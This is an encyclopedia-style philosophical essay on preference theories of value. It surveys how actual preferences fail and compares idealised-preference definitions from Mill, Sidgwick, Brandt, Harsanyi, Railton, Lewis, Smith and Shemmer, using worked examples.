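# Idealised preferences, individual and collective, as a basis for value

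## Preferences, value, and the failures of actual preferences

In ethics and welfare economics, a preference theory of value is one on which things are good because people prefer them. The best-known preference theories concern well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it. On these theories, a walk by the sea is good for someone because she prefers taking it to not taking it. If she did not care either way, the walk would not be good for her, whatever the sea was like. The main rivals are hedonism, on which only pleasure and the absence of pain matter, and objective-list theories, on which some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

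Few defenders of preference theories base them on people's actual preferences, because people want things under false impressions and fail to want things they would love. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, therefore considered identifying a person's good with what she would want if she could perfectly foresee, in feeling as well as in thought, what getting it would be like. He did not accept the proposal in the end, but according to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), it inspired John Rawls's account of a person's good, and many later philosophers defended something similar. An idealised preference is one that a person would have under better conditions of this sort. Economists and political theorists take a comparable step when they combine many people's rankings into one and call it what the society prefers, though perhaps no member holds that ranking.

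### What a preference is

A preference is the attitude of wanting one option more than another. It relates a person to two things, whereas a desire relates her to one. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain why the difference matters. If a theory measured well-being by counting a person's satisfied desires, someone who wanted a good job and a bicycle would do as well with only the bicycle as with only the job, even if she wanted the job far more. A theory based on preferences avoids this problem because she ranks the job without the bicycle above the bicycle without the job. Much of the literature is still framed in terms of desires, but most of its arguments also apply to preferences.

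Economists have sometimes defined preferences as patterns of choice. It is more useful here to treat them as mental attitudes, since people have preferences between things they could never choose between, such as winning first prize in a lottery and winning second. An intrinsic preference is a preference for something for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Heathwood describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. She cancels the trip, and then it snows. Her preference is satisfied but she is no better off, which is why preference theorists usually count only intrinsic preferences toward well-being.

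Two formal conditions recur throughout the subject. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C.

Real people often violate completeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap. Sometimes a person has not thought about a comparison, and reflection would lead her to one definite answer. Sometimes she could fill the gap in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Sometimes she cannot compare the options at all, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Many philosophers do not regard such gaps as irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*,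 most decision theorists require only that a person's existing preferences can be extended to a complete, coherent set.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the numbers represent a person's preferences. Complete and transitive preferences over a finite list of options always have one. Suppose a diner prefers ice cream to pie and pie to cake. An ordinal function records only that order, so any numbers in the right order will do.

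A cardinal function also represents how large the steps are, which requires more information about the diner. The usual method, developed by Frank Ramsey and later by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses lotteries. We assign ice cream a utility of 1 and cake a utility of 0, then offer the diner a choice between pie for certain and a ticket that gives ice cream with some probability and cake otherwise. If she is indifferent when the chance of ice cream is 80 per cent, then pie's utility equals the ticket's average utility, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

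| Dessert | Ordinal | Ordinal, other numbers | Cardinal | Cardinal, other scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 3 | 100 | 1 | 70 |
| Pie | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 60 |
| Cake | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

The two ordinal columns carry the same information, and the wide gap between 100 and 2 means nothing. The cardinal columns also show the relative sizes of the gaps, so on either scale the step from cake to pie is four times the step from pie to ice cream. The zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the figures don't imply that the diner likes pie three times as much as cake. A second diner with the same order who was indifferent at 30 per cent would have the same ordinal function as the first but a different cardinal one. Neither kind of function, on its own, permits a comparison between one diner's gain and the other's, which is a serious problem when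 adding up preferences.

### Good for her, reasonable for her, right

Philosophers have used preferences to answer at least three questions: what is good for a person, what she has reason to do, and what is morally right. A theory that plausibly answers one of these questions may be hopeless as an answer to another.

Robert Adams describes a woman who tells the truth out of love of truthfulness, though it does her great harm and benefits nobody else. Heathwood discusses this case together with an argument of Mark Overvold's. Overvold argued that an act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed, and against the agent's own interest. But if a person's interest is whatever she most wants with full information, a voluntary and informed act can never be against it, and self-sacrifice becomes impossible, which is absurd. One response is to exclude some preferences, such as those based on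 moral ideals, from the account of well-being. Heathwood prefers to keep them and to measure well-being by the total satisfaction in a life. Self-sacrifice is then possible, because the outcome a person most prefers can contain less satisfaction for her than another outcome she could have brought about.

A theory of reasons can count more preferences than a theory of a person's own good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, observes that philosophers who base reasons for action on informed preferences have typically seen no need to single out those connected with the agent's own good. If the woman cares about truthfulness, that may be reason enough for her to tell the truth, whatever it does to her life. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes what someone has most reason to do from what it would be rational for her to do given her beliefs. If a man drinks poisoned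 wine that he has no cause to suspect, he acts rationally but does what he has most reason not to do.

Whether an act is morally right depends partly on how it affects other people. According to preference utilitarianism, the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. This view needs an account of what is good for each person, a way to compare one person's good with another's, and a decision about whether to count preferences such as the wish to see a rival suffer. So one person's preferences, however well informed, do not determine what is right on their own, though they may well help determine it.

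### Making a thing good and indicating that it is good

Preferences might be evidence of what is valuable, as an opinion poll is evidence of who will win an election, or they might make things valuable, as votes make someone the winner.

Subjectivism about well-being is the claim that a thing is good for someone because of her attitudes to it. Sobel insists that a person's desires must ground her good, and that it would not be enough for them to match it, even without exception. Parfit makes the same point with deception. Suppose everyone agrees that it is bad for a person when others deceive her. On a preference theory, it is bad for her because she does not want it, whereas on an objective-list theory, she does not want it because it is bad for her. The two theories would still be different even if they agreed in every case that ever arose.

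Economists have disagreed about whether preference satisfaction is welfare or preferences only help to measure it. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, thought that welfare consists of states of consciousness, which can be measured indirectly through preferences expressed in money. Later welfare economists, on Heathwood's account, dropped the states of consciousness and took the satisfaction of preferences to be welfare itself. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare cannot be preference satisfaction, because people's preferences are not always self-interested and false beliefs lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, adds that economists don't need to equate the two, since preferences may serve as evidence of well-being whatever well-being turns out to be. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman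 and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that this does not yet fully solve the problem, since someone still has to show that preferences are good evidence of well-being.

The philosophical difficulties about idealised preferences arise mostly from the claim that preferences make things good. If preferences are only evidence of what is good, idealising them needs no special defence, because well-informed preferences are better evidence than confused ones. But if preferences make things good, there is no independent truth about a person's good for them to be evidence of. A theorist who sets aside a person's actual preference in favour of a hypothetical one therefore cannot justify the change by saying that the hypothetical preference is closer to the truth about that person's good. The theorist needs another reason, and must also explain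 how an attitude that nobody has can make anything good for anybody.

### Four ways in which actual preferences go wrong

Sobel opens his discussion with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. She does not know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy and short. Her preference is defective because it rests on a false belief. Information seems like the natural remedy, since she would presumably stop wanting the marriage if she knew what it would be like.

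A theory of value may not need to correct every preference that rests on a false belief. Greaves and Lederman describe a man, Ahmed, who wants to catch the seven o'clock train and wrongly thinks he must leave home at six, when he could leave at half past. He prefers to leave at six only as a means to catching the train. He wants two things for their own sake, to catch the train and to stay at home as long as he can. Neither of these preferences needs correcting, so a theory that counts only intrinsic preferences already gives the right answer.

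The woman's case is harder if she wants the marriage for its own sake. Heathwood replies to a similar example, in which a man craves a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has developed an allergy to cherries. Heathwood suggests that eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him all things considered, because it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. This explains why eating the pie is bad for him without idealising his desires. One could say the same of a bad marriage, which would frustrate many of the woman's later desires. But this reply still implies that the marriage is good for her in itself, at least to some extent. People who think that is false, and not just that the good is outweighed, will want to idealise.

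Sobel's other example is a man who would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and has no desire to. He lacks a preference for pineapple rather than having a mistaken one, so a theory confined to his current preferences cannot count it as good for him. Knowing how it tastes would give him that preference.

Parfit shows that even a contented person's actual preferences are not enough to determine which option is better for him. Someone chooses to stay at home and read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. Had he gone to the party, he would never have regretted that either. If being satisfied with his choice showed that it was the better one, each evening would have been better than the other, which is a contradiction. The theory therefore has to include the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently. Those preferences are hypothetical but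 not idealised, since he need not be wiser at the party than at home. For the pineapple, too, it may be enough to ask how the man would feel while eating it.

Information can also give a person a preference that does him no good. James Griffin gives the example of caviar, which he would want if he had a trained palate. Giving it to him now, while his palate is untrained, would not benefit him. This is one reason some philosophers ask what an informed version of a person would want for the actual person, rather than what the informed version would want for himself.

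Now suppose that the diner prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. Greaves and Lederman use this cycle as an example of incoherence. If one outcome is better for a person than a second, and the second is better for her than a third, then the third is not better for her than the first, though a few philosophers deny even this. Cyclic preferences therefore cannot determine how well off she is. They also serve her badly in practice. If she starts with ice cream, she will pay ten cents to exchange it for cake, another ten to exchange the cake for pie, and another ten to exchange the pie for ice cream. She then has the ice cream she started with and thirty cents less, and the trading can begin again. This money-pump argument assumes that she will always pay something for a preferred exchange, whatever she has already paid, and critics have questioned that assumption.

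The diner may know everything about the three desserts. An example from Schumm, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how someone's preferences could form a cycle even when they can see all the options clearly. Each of three boxes holds a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. The person prefers the first box to the second for its red ornament, the second to the third for its green one, and the third to the first for its blue one, while in each comparison the ornaments of the other two colours seem equally attractive. Noticing finer differences might break some cycles of this kind, but nothing guarantees that it would. The theory therefore needs a separate condition of rationality that rules out cycles.

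A diner who prefers cake to ice cream, ice cream to pie, and pie to cake has incoherent preferences. A coherence condition rules out this cycle but does not specify which ranking should replace it. If she reverses her preference for cake over ice cream, her ranking becomes ice cream, pie, cake. If she instead reverses her preference for ice cream over pie, it becomes pie, cake, ice cream. If she reverses only her preference for pie over cake, it becomes cake, ice cream, pie. Each ranking is coherent and requires changing a single preference, so "what she would prefer if she were coherent" does not pick out one ranking unless something else in her psychology decides between them.

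The fourth case is Parfit's. He imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her hopes and fears of success. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will not last. Parfit uses this case to show that we can want something to happen whether or not we go on wanting it. He makes his point about well-being with another stranger, who has what people believe to be a fatal disease and recovers long after Parfit has forgotten him. If every preference counts, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. The woman on the train raises the same difficulty, since if she succeeds years later and he never hears of it, it is hard to see how he has benefited.

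This defect is remoteness, and more information does nothing to remove it. Parfit could know every detail of the woman's life and want her to succeed all the more. What the theory needs is a restriction on which preferences bear on a person's well-being, and philosophers have proposed several:

- Parfit describes a "Success Theory", which counts only preferences about one's own life. It excludes the stranger but includes an exiled father's wish to have been a good parent, so that his life goes worse if the upbringing he gave his children ruins them, even if he never finds out.
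- Overvold counts only preferences for states of affairs that cannot obtain unless the person exists at the time. Heathwood objects that this leaves out the devoted supporter who wants nothing so much as for her team to win.
- Heathwood's own suggestion is that the person must be aware that she has got what she wanted. The supporter then benefits and Parfit does not. But a husband whose wife's affair never comes to light suffers no harm from it, and many people think that he does.

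Each of these is right about the case of the strangers but arguably wrong about some other case. A remote preference is also defective only as a guide to well-being. Parfit's wish for the woman's success could still give him a reason to help her if he had the chance, and a moral theory might count it too.

More information could remove the false belief and supply the missing preference, a coherence condition could rule out the cycle, and a limit on subject matter could exclude the preference about the stranger. Even together, these conditions would not exclude some odd preferences. Rawls imagined a gifted man who wants only to count blades of grass, and this man need not be ignorant, incoherent or concerned with anyone's life but his own. (People who want little because little was ever open to them are a different problem.) Greaves and Lederman rule out adding that a rational person would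 not want to count grass. On a preference theory, preferences make things good, so a theorist who excludes a preference because its object is worthless is relying on some other standard of worth and no longer has a preference theory.

### The sense in which a preference set is fictional

An idealised preference set is a fiction in the sense that nobody actually holds it. For example, nobody holds the preferences a woman would have if she knew how her marriage would turn out. But the contents of the set are not arbitrary, because there can be facts about what someone would prefer. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water, and there can be a fact about whether a man would enjoy pineapple even if he dies without tasting it. Sidgwick said of his own proposal, in a passage Parfit quotes, that its ideal element is "entirely interpretable in terms of fact, actual or hypothetical".

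Some idealised preferences may be less like the sugar than like a coin that nobody tosses, where perhaps nothing settles how it would have landed. The three kinds of gap in a person's preferences show where to expect this. If reflection would lead her to one definite answer, there is a fact about what she would prefer, although she has never held the preference. If reflection could lead her to any of several answers, as with the diner and her cycle, there may be a fact only about the range. If she could never compare the options on the same terms, the idealised set has a gap too. Idealised preferences would be hard to discover even if they were all definite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances.

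A collective preference is fictional for another reason, which is that it may not be held by anyone in the group. Suppose two people must rank desserts together. One prefers ice cream to cake and cake to pie. The other prefers pie to ice cream and ice cream to cake. They agree to give two points to a first place, one to a second and none to a third. Ice cream gets three points, pie two and cake one, so the joint ranking is ice cream, pie, cake, which neither of them holds. There is still a fact about what the joint ranking is, but it depends on the rule as well as the two people, and a different rule might have produced a different ranking. Whether a group could have preferences in any fuller sense depends on what preferences are. If they are states of mind, a committee has none. Some philosophers instead identify preferences by the part they play in explaining behaviour, and on that view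 a committee might have some.

An idealised collective preference is a fiction both because it is idealised and because it is collective. To construct one, we ask what each member would prefer if she were informed and coherent, then combine the answers using a rule. The resulting ranking may match neither the actual nor the idealised preferences of any member. Whether it is definite depends on both the rule and whether each member's idealised preferences are definite.

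## Competing definitions of the idealised person

Philosophers who base value on idealised preferences agree that the person whose preferences count should know more than real people do. They disagree about how much she should know, how the knowledge should affect her, and whether to count what she would want for herself or for her uninformed self. The main definitions can be ordered so that each repairs a fault in an earlier one, although they were not always written in that order.

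### From competent judges to a perfect forecast

The oldest of these definitions is a test for comparing pleasures. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any moral obligation they feel to prefer it. If they prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is of higher quality. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill used the test to defend his claim that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, since a fool who disagrees knows only his own side of the question.

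One objection is that some people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower kind. Mill answered that they have usually lost the capacity for the higher kind, which is easily lost without use, and so can no longer judge between the two. That may often be true, but it makes the test hard to fail. If the only sign that a man has lost his capacity for poetry is that he now prefers playing cards, no preference for cards could count as evidence that poetry is not the higher pleasure.

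The more serious problem for a preference theory is that Mill's competent judges are other people. If most people who have tried both pineapple and mango prefer mango, that is weak evidence about which would be better for a man who hasn't tried both, since he might prefer pineapple. The theory needs the preference he himself would have if he met Mill's conditions for a competent judge.

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, made each person the judge of his own good. He began with Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires, and narrowed it to what a man desires for its own sake and for himself. He found this definition inadequate too, because a man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him. The man foresees the after-effects, but in Sidgwick's phrase they are not "fore-felt", so they don't weaken his desire as they should. Even apart from its after-effects,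 the thing he wants may disappoint him when he gets it. And a prudent man suppresses his desires for things he cannot get, such as perfect health, without thinking those things any less good.

Sidgwick defined the desirable as what a person would desire if they thought they could attain it by voluntary action and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual," of what attaining it would be like. On this definition, the stronger the desire would be, the more desirable the thing is.

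This definition covers one good at a time and ignores its consequences. Sidgwick first considered defining a person's "good on the whole" as what he would seek if he foresaw, and fully imagined, everything that would follow from seeking it. But a choice can change what a man wants. Someone who sinks into a coarse life may never regret it, because he has lost the desires that would have made him regret it. Sidgwick thought it all the worse for such a man if he dies a "contented pig" when he might have been something better. He therefore revised the definition to what a man would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and adequately realised in imagination, all the consequences of all the courses open to him. The man compares these courses in the present, before any of them has altered him.

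Sidgwick thought this definition admissible but preferred to define a person's good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and he considered only his own existence. A preference theorist can adopt Sidgwick's preferred definition only if reason requires nothing beyond information and consistency.

### Facts, repetition and a calm mind

Learning a fact does not always change the desires it ought to change. Someone bitten by a dog in childhood may avoid dogs all his life, even though he knows that nearly all of them are harmless. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) addresses this with a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. A fact is relevant if thinking about it would make a difference to the desire. The process excludes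 praise, blame and evaluative language, so any change comes from the facts alone. For Brandt, a desire is rational for a person if it would survive this process or be produced by it. Such a desire has, in a phrase that Loeb (1995) quotes, undergone "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic".

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is weighing an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt's advice to him is to consider which of the two jobs he would want once he had been through cognitive psychotherapy. The professor might be hesitating only because his parents taught him to revere Harvard's name. In that case, he would repeatedly picture the two jobs while recalling that he acquired this reverence as a child, and see whether his reluctance faded.

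Murphy (1999) points out that Sidgwick's idealised person has perfect information, whereas Brandt's needs only established facts. A real person could therefore at least attempt Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy. But in 1900 nobody had established that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so a smoker who had considered every available fact might still have wanted cigarettes, even though smoking was bad for him. Brandt could fairly reply that the smoker's desire was not irrational, but a definition of well-being has to account for facts that nobody yet knows.

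The economist John Harsanyi, in his article *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), distinguished a person's manifest preferences from his true preferences. Manifest preferences are the ones a person shows in his behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. His true preferences are what he would prefer if he knew every relevant fact, reasoned as carefully as possible, and was in the best frame of mind for choosing rationally. The last condition covers problems that information may not fix, as when a patient understands that an operation would save his leg but refuses it in panic. Harsanyi defined true preferences chiefly for use in a theory of what is best for society.

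It is not obvious which state of mind best supports rational choice. Calm would help the patient, but someone deciding whether to have a child may learn something from feelings a calm person would not have. Sidgwick's forecast was emotional for this sort of reason.

*Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences, followed to their conclusion, imply that only happiness ultimately matters. This has some appeal, because the misinformed person in the standard examples ends up miserable, and that misery may be what we minded all along. But Harsanyi held that people want things in the outside world as well as pleasant states of mind. A mother who wants to know what happened to her missing son, even if the truth is dreadful, need not be mistaken.

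### From example to advice

A man who speaks no French might benefit from lessons. A version of him who knew everything would already speak it and would find lessons a waste of time. If the man's good were whatever this informed version wanted for himself, the lessons would not be good for him.

The opposite problem is that the informed self may want things that are useless to the actual person, like the caviar that Griffin's untrained palate could not appreciate. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. This self most wants another hard problem to solve, but that has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

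Both problems come from treating the informed self as an example to copy. On the example model, a person's good is what her idealised self would want for itself. On the advice model, it is what her idealised self would want for her as she actually is, with her ignorance, tastes and abilities. The informed Frenchman can then recommend French lessons, and the mathematician need not recommend mathematics to the labourer.

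Philosophers do not always use these labels in the same way. Rosati (1995) describes the views of Rawls, Brandt and Railton alike as "Ideal Advisor" accounts. But of the definitions that Murphy compares, only Peter Railton's concerns what the informed person would want himself to want. Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, which includes the essay of 1986 where he set out the view, builds it up in stages:

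1. Take an actual person, A. Give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete information about his own body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history, including the laws of nature that govern them. He becomes A+, who also makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. (Some critics doubt that anyone could be in this position.)
2. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.
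3. Identify the facts about A and his circumstances that A+ would rely on in forming this wish. These facts give A what Railton calls an objective interest.
4. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of his. It is intrinsically good for A if it is in his interest without reference to any other interest.

A+'s wishes also form a ranking, so some things can be better for A than others, and something can be good for A in one respect without being best for him overall.

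In Railton's view, the facts in the third stage, not the wishes of A+, make it true that something is in A's interest. A+ does more than detect A's good, however, because the only facts about A that count towards his interests are those A+ would rely on in forming his wish. The theory therefore still depends on hypothetical preferences.

The phrase "want himself to want" works badly in some cases. Sleep is good for an insomniac, but the more he wants it, the longer he lies awake, so his informed self would want him not to want it. Railton's wider phrase, "to seek", does not help, because trying to sleep keeps him awake just as wanting to does. It would be simpler to ask what the informed self would want to happen to the actual person.

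### Imagination and coherence

David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), also relied on desires about desires, but for a different reason. An addict may desire his drug intensely and wish that he did not. Lewis concluded that the addict desires the drug without valuing it, since to value something is to desire to desire it. On his definition, something is a value for us if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which are those of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. The person has to imagine as fully as she can what it would be like for the thing to come about, but she need not know everything. Sobel reports that Lewis defended this condition on the grounds that people already imagine an option more fully when they are unsure whether it is good.

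Desires about desires can also go wrong, as when a snob wants to want opera because his neighbours do. According to Sobel, Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a theory of this kind has no good reason to prefer second-order desires to whichever desire is stronger. Smith himself defines what it is desirable for a person to do in a situation as what she would want herself to do in it if she were fully rational. She is fully rational if she has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly.

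For Smith, correct deliberation includes making one's desires more coherent and unified. Someone with many particular desires may notice that a single more general desire would explain and justify most of them. She may then acquire the general desire and give up a particular one that does not fit. On Smith's definition, a person can therefore gain new intrinsic preferences and lose old ones without a vivid experience or a new fact. Smith was writing about what people have reason to do, not what is good for them. He also made the much stronger claim that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires.

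Smith used the advice model. In a later paper he illustrated it with Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and feels like smashing his opponent in the face with his racket. If the player were fully rational, he would have no such urge and would walk over and shake hands. But if he goes near his opponent in his present state, he may hit him. His fully rational self would therefore want him to smile and leave the court quickly.

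### Lonnie's glass of milk

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He wants something familiar that will settle his stomach, but he doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon revive him and even help with his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, knows all this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids. He might well decide that if he were in Lonnie's place, he would want to want them anyway. If so, clear fluids, rather than milk, are good for Lonnie.

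Mill's test does not clearly give the same answer. His judges say which pleasure is preferable, leaving aside its consequences, and people who have tried both drinks may well enjoy milk more. They would favour clear fluids only if they compared the whole day that follows each drink.

Under Sidgwick's definitions, the milk may be desirable taken by itself, since Lonnie might want it just as much if he could perfectly forecast the first cool mouthful. But clear fluids are better for him on the whole, because he would prefer them if he could also foresee and "fore-feel" the night ahead.

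On Brandt's definition, Lonnie would dwell on the coming nausea whenever he thought of milk, until the craving weakened. This requires his dehydration to be among the available facts. Lonnie cannot detect it by introspection, but a doctor could. A traveller who lived before doctors knew about dehydration might have kept his craving through any amount of this therapy.

In Harsanyi's terms, Lonnie has a manifest preference for milk and a true preference for clear fluids. He lacks information and is too homesick and unwell to choose well. Smith's definition also favours clear fluids, because once Lonnie knows the facts, his craving for milk conflicts with his desire to get better, and giving up the craving would make his desires more coherent. Lewis's definition fits the case less easily, since it works best for things that people want for their own sake.

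This agreement is weak evidence for any of the definitions. Lonnie's main mistake is about means, like Ahmed's mistake about when to leave for his train, so a theory that counted only Lonnie's actual intrinsic preferences could also recommend clear fluids. It would have trouble recommending them only if he craved something familiar, for its own sake, more than he wanted to feel well.

The definitions give different answers when we ask whether it would be good for Lonnie to see a doctor. A fully informed Lonnie would already know that he was dehydrated, so he would go straight to the clear fluids and have no use for a diagnosis. On the example model, then, seeing a doctor is not good for him. But Lonnie-Plus, as an advisor, would want Lonnie to go.

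Railton thinks that people's actual preferences can move towards their idealised ones without anyone becoming fully informed. In his story, Lonnie, an unwell traveller, drinks milk and feels much worse. He then buys a bottle of 7-Up because it is familiar, followed by several more, and feels much better by the next morning. After more trips and illnesses, he comes to want clear drinks when he is unwell and to dislike the thought of milk, perhaps without ever learning why. Another traveller, Tad, wanted clear fluids from the start and perked up sooner than Lonnie. Railton says this is because Tad's wants matched his interests. Believing that his own wants matched his interests would not have helped Lonnie recover any sooner.

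Railton admits that this sort of learning is unreliable, and that a person can live out a normal life without recognising some of his most fundamental interests. Such learning works best when mistakes hurt quickly and people can try again, but many of the choices that matter most to them meet neither condition.

### A choice between two lives

Nora is thirty and plays the viola well enough to join an orchestra. A city health department has offered her a job. She knows the salaries, the hours and how each career is likely to go, and she wants a life of music for its own sake. She has made no mistake about means, so there is no simple error to correct.

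Nora is choosing between a life in music and one in public service. Mill's test would use the preferences of people who have lived both lives, if enough of them exist. If six in ten prefer public service, and not from a sense of duty, then public service is the better life, even if Nora would have agreed with the other four. Sidgwick's definition uses Nora's own desires. If she imagines both lives in full and still desires music more, music is better for her.

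Brandt's definition might reverse that result. Perhaps Nora came to love music because her father praised her when she practised and ignored her when she did not. If she thought about this often enough, her preference might fade, even though she had been right about what each life would be like. Sidgwick's forecast concerns only the future, so the origin of her preference is irrelevant to his definition. Even if her preference would fade, that may not discredit it. People acquire many of their deepest attachments from their parents, and a person who stopped caring about something after dwelling on its origins might have lost something good.

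Harsanyi's definition would usually agree with Sidgwick's here, unless Nora were deciding while elated by a successful concert. Lewis's could differ from both. Having imagined the two lives, Nora might still want music more, yet wish that she wanted public service more. Music would then be her true preference in Harsanyi's sense, but she would value public service in Lewis's sense.

On Smith's definition, we have to look at her other desires. She gives a tenth of her income to hospitals, loses her temper when people are treated unfairly, and enjoys helping strangers. A general desire to be useful would unify these, and a preference for public service would fit them better than a preference for music. But she could also make her desires more coherent by caring less about strangers and building her life around making beautiful things. As with the diner who ranked her desserts in a cycle, coherence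 may not determine which preference she should give up.

Under Railton's definition, what is good for Nora can differ from what her informed self would choose for herself. Nora-Plus has used unlimited powers to imagine both lives, and may now care most about public service. But when she considers being in Nora's place, with Nora's temperament, she may foresee that Nora would sit at her desk longing for the orchestra. She could then want public service for herself and music for Nora.

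| Definition | What it adds | What it holds fixed | Whose wishes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Experience of both pleasures | The capacity to enjoy both | Most experienced judges, for themselves |
| Sidgwick | Complete foresight, felt as well as known | The person's present tendencies to desire | The person with this foresight, for herself |
| Brandt | Available facts, brought to mind vividly and repeatedly | The way her desires respond to facts | The person after therapy, for herself |
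| Harsanyi | All relevant facts, careful reasoning, a suitable state of mind | Her basic desires | The informed person, for herself |
| Railton | All the facts about herself and her situation, unlimited powers of thought, no errors about means | The actual person's constitution and circumstances | The informed self, for the actual person |
| Lewis | The fullest possible imaginative acquaintance | Her dispositions to value things | The person who has imagined the option, for her own desires |
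| Smith | True beliefs in place of false ones, and maximal coherence | Her situation, but few particular desires | The fully rational self, for the actual person |

Defending what a definition holds fixed about a person is often harder than defending what it adds. If a definition held nothing about Nora fixed, her idealised self could want anything, and there would be no reason to call that self's preferences hers. But Nora may be wondering whether to become a different sort of person, and Rosati objects that full-information accounts cannot properly address that question because they identify a person with her current motivations. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are themselves part of her motivations. This reply helps if Nora already has an ideal of service that conflicts with her love of music, but it helps less if she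 would acquire that ideal only by living a life of service.

### What the advisor could justify

Shemmer argues that Railton does not explain how Nora-Plus, Nora's informed self, is to decide what Nora should want. A man may wish that his neighbour would clean their shared path more often, but this shows only what the man wants. Likewise, if an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self, we would conclude that he had a perverse wish to see his actual self suffer, not that hard labour was good for him. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because to be benevolent is to aim at someone's well-being, which is what Railton set out to define. Shemmer thinks it would be just as circular to tell the informed self to leave out whatever the actual person would not enjoy.

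Shemmer therefore proposes requirements that do not mention well-being. The advisor must have good reason to want what he wants for the actual person. He must also respect that person's autonomy, which requires at least that he could in principle justify his advice to the person or to someone the person has good reason to trust. Finally, there must be a definite answer to the question of what he would want.

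An example shows what these requirements rule out. A man is about to drink what he thinks is gin, but it is really bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. Shemmer considers four ways to understand the claim that the man's informed self wants him not to want the drink.

The advisor might want the desire simply to go away. But nothing the man knows or wants has changed, so his desire would vanish for no reason, and a reasonable advisor would want such a break in his psychology only if it prevented something worse. The advisor might instead imagine that the man knows everything the advisor knows. The two would then be the same, and so would what is good for each of them, which defeats the purpose of the advice model. Or the advisor might imagine that the man learns only what his informed self wants him to want. The man could then change his mind for a reason, but the advisor could still want anything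 for him.

Shemmer's fourth reading limits which desires the advisor may want the man to have. It must be rational for the man to adopt them on learning that his informed self wants him to have them. Whether it is rational depends on whether the advisor could justify the desires to him or to someone he trusts.

The restriction causes no trouble if the glass contains petrol, because the man would rather not die and could check what is in the glass. But suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has discovered that he loves vanilla. Shemmer argues that the advisor could not justify recommending vanilla. Tasting it caused the informed self to prefer it but did not give him a reason to, unless vanilla is a means to something the man already wants. If the advisor claims that vanilla produces exactly the delight the man once got from some other food, nobody can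 check whether the two sensations are alike. Even an informed person's tastes may change with further experience, and advice based on them would change too, so there would be no definite answer about what is good for the man. The advisor can therefore appeal only to what the man already wants, or has good reason to want, and to publicly available information about how to get it.

Shemmer accepts that this conflicts with what most people believe about well-being. Someone in the mood for an action film goes to the latest Bond. It is good of its kind, but while watching he starts to long for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. His informed self knows that he would have enjoyed a drama much more. Yet nothing anyone could have told him beforehand would have justified a change of mind, so on the fourth reading we cannot say that the drama would have been better for him. The same goes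 for a man who deeply hates gay people, whose informed self lost that hatred after two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man. The informed self thinks that prejudice is limiting the actual man's happiness, but the actual man could only suppose that his informed self had gone mad. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either Railton's definition or our intuitions about cases like these.

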